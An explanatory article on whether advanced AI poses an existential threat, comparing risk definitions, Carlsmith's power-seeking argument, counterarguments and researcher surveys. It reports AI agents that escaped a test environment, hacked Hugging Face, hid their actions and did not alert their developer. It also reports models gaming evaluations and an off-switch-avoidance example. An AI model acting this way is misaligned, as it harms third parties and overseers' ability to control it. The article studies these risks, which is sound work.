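# Is Advanced AI an Existential Threat? Estimates by Policy Elites and AI Researchers Compared

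## What does it mean to call AI an existential threat?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction, or leave people alive but permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Estimates of its likelihood range from practically zero to near certainty, and prominent computer scientists hold positions at both ends. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about what AI will be able to do and whether people can control it. Some of it arises because people use "existential threat" to mean different events over different periods, so their percentages may not be comparable.

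*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper predates the AI systems now under debate, but it already listed a badly programmed superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans across most intellectual work) among the possible causes. In *The Precipice* (2020), another philosopher, Toby Ord, put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and the chance of one from AI, the largest source of risk, at about one in ten.

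On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. Leaders from Meta did not sign. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. The organizers wanted to make the subject easier to raise. They wrote in the preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).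 The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, so someone who put the risk at one in a thousand and someone who put it at nine in ten could both sign it in good conscience.

### Extinction, catastrophe, disempowerment and loss of control

Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device to do so. This is a case of misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal that its makers did not intend. The claim that AI could cause extinction is hard to support because people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Anyone arguing for it must explain what would kill the survivors after the institutions around them had gone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could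 AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that even a disaster that killed billions would not amount to extinction.

Extinction also differs somewhat from existential catastrophe. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe would be dying out early. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* accordingly includes "premature extinction" in its definition. An existential catastrophe could also leave people alive, for example if civilization collapsed and the survivors could never rebuild it.

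A global catastrophe is mass death short of extinction. For example, a terrorist group might use AI to design a virus that kills 50 million people before vaccines end the outbreak. This would be misuse, meaning deliberate harm, on a scale with few precedents, but societies could recover within a few generations. Bostrom calls such risks "endurable", though he adds that this does not make them acceptable. There is no agreed minimum death toll for a global catastrophe, so each survey needs its own.

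Permanent disempowerment is harder to picture because it need not involve a disaster. Humans survive but lose control over their future for good. For example, ministries, courts, banks and armies might hand their decisions to AI systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason. Elections would continue, but after some decades no elected government could change what the systems do, because nobody else would know how to run these institutions and the systems would control every means of replacing them. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people in this position could be numerous and even prosperous. They call the loss of control existential only if it is permanent, with no realistic way back. Delegation, dependence and a temporary interruption of control do not suffice.

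Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Without ever injuring anyone, a system might copy itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries, earn the money to pay for them, and keep running because nobody can find and delete every copy.

The term "loss of control" has no settled definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, uses it only where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum",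 and on the loosest reading it includes a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) limits "strict" loss of control to events of maximal severity and permanence, such as extinction.

Whether a real event counts as loss of control depends on the definition used. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports several incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI models escaped the boundaries meant to contain them and acted against real computer systems. These incidents plausibly count as loss of control under the European wording. They probably do not under the stricter wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, since nothing suggests that the developers had lost the means to stop their models.

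The same report separates active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer direct what happens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further, arguing that humans can lose control even if no AI system gains it. If the loss covers society's main decisions and nobody can ever undo it, the result is permanent disempowerment. But *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) acknowledges that an irreversible loss of control will not always end in extinction or catastrophe, though it would probably lock in a worse future.

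Unless humanity disappears slowly through falling births, extinction would involve mass death. Leaving that exception aside, a consistent person must consider AI-caused extinction no more likely than AI-caused mass death on any scale by the same date. Loss of control has no such fixed relation to mass death, because people could lose control of AI and all survive, and a terrorist could kill millions with a system that follows every instruction.

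Sienicki and Sienicki set out the arithmetic for combining the routes. Write C for a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and E for any of the permanent outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment). Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

Suppose, using invented figures, that someone sees a 10 percent chance of the catastrophe and a 5 percent chance that, if it happened, it would be permanent in one of these ways. Together these give a risk of 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent. If the same person also sees a 3 percent chance that humanity slides into permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe, the total is 3.5 percent. A survey question only about deaths would miss most of that risk, because the 3 percent involves no mass death.

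### What an estimate has to specify

An estimate of "the risk from AI" is misleading unless it specifies the outcome, the deadline, the cause and any conditions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, that it would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and that it would drive humanity extinct within 50 years. The median answer to the question about control was 33 percent. Most respondents put the probability of extinction below 1 percent, even though that question covered a period five times as long.

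Deadlines do more work than they seem to. Take a person who believes that AI has a constant 0.2 percent chance of ending humanity in any given year. The chance over n years is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which comes to about 2 percent over ten years, 9.5 percent over fifty and 18 percent over a hundred. The belief is the same throughout. (A constant yearly risk is a simplification, and most people who worry about AI expect the danger to bunch around the arrival of particular capabilities.)

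Estimates of existential risk from AI often don't specify how directly AI must cause the catastrophe. It may be unclear, for example, whether AI counts as the cause if a system misreads a radar signal and two governments then start a nuclear war. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, put the probability of doom at 5 to 50 percent in October 2026 and explained that the figure depended on the definition of doom. His range included all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays some causal role. Someone who counts only scenarios in which AI systems turn against their makers is estimating the probability of a smaller class of events.

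Many forecasts hold only if something else happens first, such as rapid AI progress or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. When people quote a forecast, this condition is the easiest part to leave out. The overall risk is the conditional estimate multiplied by the probability of the condition, plus the chance that the condition fails and catastrophe happens anyway. For example, someone who sees a 40 percent chance of superintelligence this century, a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if it arrives, and no danger otherwise is forecasting a 20 percent chance of catastrophe this century.

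All these difficulties apply to "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use it, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. It began as shorthand among people who shared much of the same background. In 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, it spread to newspapers and podcasts, where that shared background was missing.

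One person can give very different estimates of the risk from AI. In April 2023, the AI safety specialist Paul Christiano estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a roughly 20 percent chance of extinction. Either number could be called his p(doom). Hinton's figure is above 50 percent based on his own impression, but 10 to 20 percent all things considered. In autumn 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave more than 10 percent for human extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 50 percent if someone creates superintelligence, so we can't tell from these two numbers which of them is more pessimistic.

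### Probabilities without frequencies

There are no past cases of AI wiping out its makers from which to calculate a rate, so every figure in this debate is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes that an event will happen given what they know. Bostrom uses "probability" in this sense, as the "best current subjective estimate", and illustrates it with the first atomic bomb. Some physicists on the project feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This later proved physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time because the people who had to decide could not yet rule it out.

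A survey of such estimates therefore measures opinion. If a thousand researchers answer 5 percent, that is good evidence of what researchers believe but much weaker evidence about AI, and how much weaker is disputed. Events cannot easily settle who was right either, because a century without extinction would not show that an estimate of 10 percent was wrong.

Survey reports often summarize many answers in one figure, and using the mean instead of the median can nearly triple it. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, while the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five people answer 1, 1, 2, 5 and 60 percent, the median is 2 percent and the mean is 13.8 percent. If the highest answer changes from 60 to 95 percent, the mean rises by seven points and the median stays the same. Answers about AI catastrophe tend to be lopsided in this way because most people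 give low numbers, nobody can go below zero, and a minority goes very high. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years was 5 percent, and the mean was 14.4 percent. The median is a better guide to a typical respondent, but the mean also reflects how high the alarmed minority's estimates are, which may be what a government wants to know.

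Even a median can mislead if people are divided into groups with very different views. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found a median of 33 percent on the control question, but the answers clustered at low and high values on either side of it, and the middle half of respondents ranged from 15 to 75 percent.

### Whose estimates?

AI researchers are people who publish or work on the technical development of AI, whatever they think of its dangers. AI safety specialists work mainly on reducing severe risks from AI, a career choice that partly reflects how likely they think those risks are. Laboratory staff work for the companies that build the most advanced systems. They are the first to see unreleased models and usually have a financial stake in the outcome. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers from these companies signed an open letter warning that AI development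 might outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. The letter shows that many of them are worried, but it can't show what share of their colleagues would agree, because the signatories chose to take part.

The policy elite are the officials, legislators and their staff, military leaders, and think-tank experts who make or directly shape public policy. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years, so it is uncertain how far their skill carries over to forecasts for the year 2100. The public is everyone else. Pollsters can at least try to sample the public at random, but for most of the expert groups nobody has a full list of members to draw from.

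The same person can belong to several of these groups. Christiano worked on AI safety at OpenAI before becoming head of research at the US government's AI Safety Institute, so he could appear in a survey of researchers, safety specialists or policy professionals. The groups also overlap heavily in the national security survey. Of its 111 respondents, 87 percent had served in the US government, but 55 percent named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, and more than 93 percent had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. The organizers found respondents through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this convenience sample may overrepresent people who already regard AI as an important issue. A member of Congress who has never worked on AI also belongs to the policy elite, and may think quite differently.

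## How could advanced AI destroy or disempower humanity, and what speaks against it?

Three accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe dominate the debate. In the first, AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones and take power to achieve them. In the second, people use AI to kill on a scale they could not manage without it. In the third, institutions gradually hand their decisions to AI until humans are permanently disempowered. If every AI system did exactly what its user wanted, only the first danger would disappear. Deliberate misuse would, if anything, become easier, and institutions could continue to hand over their decisions.

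### Misaligned systems that seek power

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a detailed version of the argument about misaligned goals. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it while working on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. The paper considers hypothetical AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. Their models of the world also represent, with reasonable accuracy, what they could gain by having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

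The risk begins in training because, with current methods, developers search for a system that scores well on some measurable behavior without directly controlling or understanding the objective it ends up with. A company might, for example, train a system to raise its profits and end up with one whose plans aim to raise *reported* profits. Under normal conditions nobody could tell the difference, and the system would pass its tests. But money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any objective, including this one, and an auditor who might correct the figures is an obstacle to it. A system that plans well enough would therefore try to secure those resources and keep the auditor from correcting the figures. "Seeking power" refers to this behavior, whether or not the system feels ambition.

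As long as people can detect and undo a grab for power, a strategic AI system does better by behaving well, and that may remain true long after its release. It could gain influence peacefully by providing services that people pay for. By the time its plans openly conflict with human wishes, it may have too many copies for anyone to delete. Carlsmith contrasts this with an accident at a nuclear plant, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup.

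Writers on the subject often compare humans facing AI with chimpanzees facing humans. The fate of chimpanzees now depends on a more intelligent species, and ours might come to depend on more intelligent AI. Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice has never depended on them. More importantly, chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people decide how to build and train AI systems.

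### Deliberate misuse

In the usual scenario, someone who wants to cause mass death but lacks the expertise gets it from an AI model whose safeguards fail, and the harm spreads faster than governments can respond. Biological weapons get much of the attention because a contagious disease can travel far beyond where it starts.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, record that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing such weapons. Failing to rule out such help does not show that the models provide it. Much of the dispute concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire in a laboratory and rarely write down. If it matters a great deal, a chatbot's instructions will be of little use to a beginner. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation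 AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that developers rely too much on this supposed barrier and so have a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed for a bomb. His success is evidence against treating inexperience as a dependable safeguard, though a single case involving explosives doesn't show how often other people fail, and biology poses different problems.

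Even a successful attack would more likely end in a global catastrophe than in extinction. Few people want to kill everyone, including themselves, and an attacker with political aims needs survivors to rule. But AI could also make a dictatorship much harder to overthrow than any in the past, because a ruler whose army and police consist mostly of AI systems no longer depends on officers who might refuse an order. This would amount to permanent disempowerment for nearly everyone, although a few humans would still be in charge.

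### A gradual transfer of decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could be disempowered without an attack or a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people tolerably well, partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. They also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering, and that we underrate it because it has always been there.

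In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of economic output, and around 60 percent of output pays for labor. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all work, firms that let it make their decisions would outcompete firms that insist on human oversight. Wages would shrink as a share of the economy, and so would households' spending power. Businesses would then increasingly serve whoever has the money, which may mean other automated businesses. People would also stop training for occupations they expect to disappear, which would speed up the replacement.

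The same thing happens to governments. A state that draws most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to invest in its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can become less responsive to their populations. Automated security forces would remove another check, because human soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI would also weaken a limit on harmful ideologies. Those that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with them, but an ideology that machines produce and pass on could outlast the people it harms.

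One reply is that institutions can restrain each other. The state could, for example, tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people's welfare would then depend on the state's continued goodwill, because citizens who live on government payments have less leverage over the government than citizens whose taxes fund it.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In the relative form, people may be richer than they are today but have less and less say over where the economy and the state are heading. In the absolute form, automated businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the absolute form through a causal chain in which capable AI becomes widely used and displaces people from paid work, leaving them unable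 to afford to survive. Because no single system causes the harm, the paper places most safeguards downstream, in how societies integrate AI and provide for people.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from lost economic leverage to lost political control. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, though it had built its democratic institutions before it found the oil. Voters might likewise secure ownership of AI companies, or legal limits on automated policing, while they still have the power to insist on them. Kulveit and colleagues offer proposals but think that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they all assume, explicitly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while many jobs still needed people, workers would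 keep some bargaining power.

### Carlsmith's calculation

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives no overall probability for its scenario. Carlsmith estimated one for his by dividing the argument about misaligned AI into six premises covering the period to 2070 and estimating the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
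| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
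| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

In full, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percent.

Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build an APS system that would never seek power in any circumstances. His estimate for the difficulty of alignment is still only 40 percent because developers just need a system that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually encounters, and they can limit its abilities and monitor its use. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, unless systems successfully deceive their testers. A trillion dollars in damage is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expects smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to respond, and even after trillion-dollar losses he thinks it somewhat more likely than not that humanity would keep control.

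Because the six numbers are multiplied, the result changes in proportion to any one of them. Doubling the figure for the difficulty of alignment to 80 percent gives a total of 10 percent, while cutting it to 10 percent gives 1.3 percent. Certainty that APS systems will be feasible raises the total only to 7.9 percent. But modest changes in the same direction compound quickly. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures gives 12 percent, and subtracting ten points from each gives 1.8 percent.

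Carlsmith's sensitivity tests gave results from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. His note gives no new figures for the separate premises, so readers can't tell which ones he revised. Raising just two of them, feasibility to 90 percent and the difficulty of alignment to 60 percent, would have been enough, since the product is then 10.7 percent.

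The 5 percent also excludes misuse and a gradual transfer of decisions. Moreover, a catastrophe from power-seeking AI could occur even if one of the premises were false. For example, people might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. A commenter on *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai*, the forum post that presented the paper, questioned whether the chance that all six premises hold equals the total chance of catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI. Carlsmith's paper treats the 5 percent as a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two.

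Multiplying the probabilities of a long chain of premises can mislead. People hesitate to put any single step above 80 or 90 percent, so the more steps an argument has, the less likely its conclusion appears. Three steps at 80 percent each give 51 percent, and ten give 11 percent. Forecasters also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. If misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, then warnings and safeguards have failed, and a forecaster should take that into account when judging the next step.

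Both of these biases would make Carlsmith's figure too low. A sceptic can reply that a detailed story often seems more convincing than it should, and Carlsmith himself felt that his was "a very specific way things could go". He tried a shorter version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again came to about 5 percent. This is a weak check, since he chose those figures to be consistent with the longer version. But a short argument can leave steps unstated, and so can a forecast that all will be well, which requires developers to notice the dangerous systems, competitors to refrain from deploying them, and governments to react in time. The number of premises therefore matters less than whether each probability is reasonable given the earlier premises.

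### Does AI need a will to survive?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that people wrongly project their own drives onto machines. Animals have a survival instinct because evolution favored those that stayed alive, and humans compete for dominance because they descend from social primates. AI systems have no such history, so on this view a machine could be extremely intelligent without wanting to rule anyone, unless somebody built that desire into it.

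This seems right about instincts, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if someone switches it off, so staying on is useful to it even if nobody gave it a wish to live. This reasoning applies only to systems that plan far enough ahead to take the off switch into account, and whose objectives don't include accepting correction. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that training strongly against visible power-seeking would help a lot.

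Incidents in July 2026 bear on this disagreement. AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a widely used open-source code library. Researchers from two independent organizations, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while trying to do well on their assigned task. Ajeya Cotra, who co-led the investigation, described the incident as orders of magnitude larger and more complex than earlier cases of unintended behavior by AI agents. Defense One (2026) reported that Anthropic's models were behind a breakout in the same month.

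The agents often acknowledged in their messages that hacking real companies had nothing to do with the assignment, but most carried on. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that only a handful of roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. One agent refrained from deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's systems, citing the ethical risks, but kept using the access it had gained.

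Some agents also sacrificed themselves to help the others. That fits LeCun's premise better than his conclusion. These systems showed no overriding attachment to their own survival, yet they still broke out, concealed what they were doing and attacked someone else's computers, apparently because this helped with the task. Judging by this case, a system can be dangerous without anything like a will to live. But the agents' aims, as far as the messages show, were much narrower than lasting power over people.

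### How hard is it to kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the US research organization RAND Corporation, worked with colleagues on a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. He describes their approach in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started from the hypothesis that humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out, and looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

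Even if an AI system could set off every nuclear warhead, enough people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter to continue the species. Disease is a more serious threat, but it would also be unlikely to kill everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for an eventual recovery. Whoever wanted extinction would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some regions habitable. Only the secret production of enormous quantities of far more powerful greenhouse gases might leave none. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarizes the findings as showing that extinction is possible but extremely difficult to cause, and that pandemics are a greater threat than nuclear war or climate change.

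Vermeer and his colleagues also argue that an AI system could cause human extinction only if it met four conditions. It would have to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that do the killing, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep functioning after the people who maintain its hardware were gone. The attempt would also take a long time, which would give people chances to notice it.

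This is a good answer to anyone who infers "AI could kill us all" from "AI could start a terrible war". It is less effective against Carlsmith, whose fifth premise requires only permanent disempowerment. Requiring extinction to be an objective also suits an attack better than neglect. Humans have driven many species to extinction by clearing forests and draining wetlands, mostly without any hostility toward the animals. In the harsher version of gradual disempowerment, people die out because they can no longer obtain food and energy, without any system aiming at that result. But such a process would be slow and visible, and billions of people would resist it. Defenders of the scenario therefore have to explain why the resistance would fail, and they argue that people would already have lost their economic and military leverage.

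### Slow adoption and faster research

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. Their argument depends on separating the invention of a method from the products built with it and from the adoption of those products. A laboratory may announce a new model within months of the last one, but a hospital has to test it, train staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy regulators. Where errors have serious consequences, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, which would give institutions time to adapt. In World Bank slides with the same title, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product based on it is useful.

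*AI is Not Normal Technology* is a direct reply. It disputes that gradual effects would make AI continuous with past technologies, and therefore normal. Effects may come slowly at first and then speed up. It also disputes that AI is merely a tool that people can control without further technical breakthroughs. Kulveit and colleagues add that competition puts slow adopters at a disadvantage. A bank that keeps humans in every decision may be safer, but it may also lose its customers. Their scenario is already gradual, so slow adoption would delay it without necessarily changing the outcome.

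AI companies are the most important exception to slow adoption, because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. METR studied how much this was speeding up work at Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered a range of 1.3 to 3 times possible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup. It attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to the use of AI in research, though it considered that share very uncertain.

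METR had unusually good access, but the published evidence is thinner than these numbers suggest. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that explaining exactly what drives the speedup could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This reason is sensible, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models.

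The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Employees gave far higher estimates, saying in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Humans still direct the work, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training entirely on its own.

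Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this, because METR measured the invention of better models, while their own claim is that hospitals, courts and banks are slow to adopt them. They have also long argued that benchmark scores are a poor guide to economic effects. But their argument holds only if institutions adapt faster than the danger grows, and faster research makes that harder. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains how recursive self-improvement could speed up research. If each model does more of the work on the next one, each arrives sooner and leaves less time for safety checks. AI researchers disagree about how far this will go. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the following twelve months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

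The attack on Hugging Face shows another limit of the argument from slow adoption. Regulators and cautious managers can delay the authorized use of AI, but they had no opportunity to delay this attack, because the agents reached the systems of an organization that had not adopted them.

### From escaped agents to extinction

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control in their strict sense, but were improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously. They also warned that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Five months later, agents left a test environment. This means that the relevant abilities had come further than many people thought, but it doesn't refute the February judgment, since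 OpenAI could apparently still stop the agents. In Planned Obsolescence's *the hugging face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators gives a personal view that the attack was a major warning shot, and guesses that it was possibly the last one before something worse.

The evidence affects some of Carlsmith's premises more than others. In 2021 he thought it 65 percent likely that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. Over the past year, agents have planned together, hidden their actions and broken into other organizations' systems, and AI has noticeably sped up AI research. A figure above 90 percent is now easier to defend. If his other estimates stay the same, however, this raises his overall risk estimate only from 5 percent to between 7 and 8 percent.

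The difficulty of alignment matters more, and the incident is evidence for both sides. Many agents from a leading developer did things the developer did not want, and most continued after acknowledging that they were outside their instructions. But this happened during testing, where Carlsmith hoped many such failures would come to light. How reassuring this is depends on whether the next models behave the same way when they identify the situation as a test in their reasoning.

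The risk also depends on people's ability to correct course. OpenAI published a technical report and let outsiders investigate. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump opposed it. Carlsmith had expected early accidents to produce this kind of response and competition to weaken it.

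All of this is much better evidence about what AI systems can do than about whether they could end humanity. The agents met only part of one of RAND's four requirements, by hiding what they were doing. The reports give no sign that they aimed at extinction or controlled weapons or factories, and they ran on computers that people power and repair. The incident is also weak evidence about gradual disempowerment, which would show up over years in tax revenues, wages and who makes decisions in government. Stronger evidence for the power-seeking route would be a system that kept itself running for months and covered its own costs while a government was seriously trying to remove it.

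## How likely do AI researchers think it is?

The typical AI researcher who answers a survey puts the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, at 5 or 10 percent. A minority give very high estimates, which usually raises the mean to between 14 and 20 percent. AI safety specialists and some employees of the leading AI companies give even higher estimates, but the evidence about them comes from small groups and people who chose to speak up.

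### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of the project's 2023 survey. The researchers collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five major conferences or in one journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 of them and offered each $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. They kept the invitation vague about the subject so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially likely to reply. Of those invited, 2,778 (15 percent) responded in October 2023.

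To keep the survey short, the team gave most questions to random subsets of respondents. One group of 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. The question had no deadline and covered both outcomes, so a researcher who thought AI might permanently take control but leave everyone alive could still give a high probability. Another 655 researchers answered the same question for the next 100 years. Their median was also 5 percent, and their mean was 14.4 percent.

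On four questions about outcomes as bad as extinction, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. The share was highest for the question about humans being unable to control AI systems. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed its questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that all four versions produced similar answers.

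Many researchers who are optimistic about advanced AI still take extinction seriously. One of the four questions asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100 percent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave at least 5 percent to extremely good ones. Only one respondent in ten put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 25 percent or more.

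Grace and colleagues also asked researchers about an argument behind the fear of misaligned AI, Stuart Russell's claim that an advanced system gives you exactly what you ask for, which may not be what you want. Of the respondents, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI, but most did not think it more valuable to work on now. Researchers also judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. They rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only trait to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. Carlsmith's argument depends on this behavior, so many researchers who accept that alignment is a serious problem may doubt the later steps of his argument.

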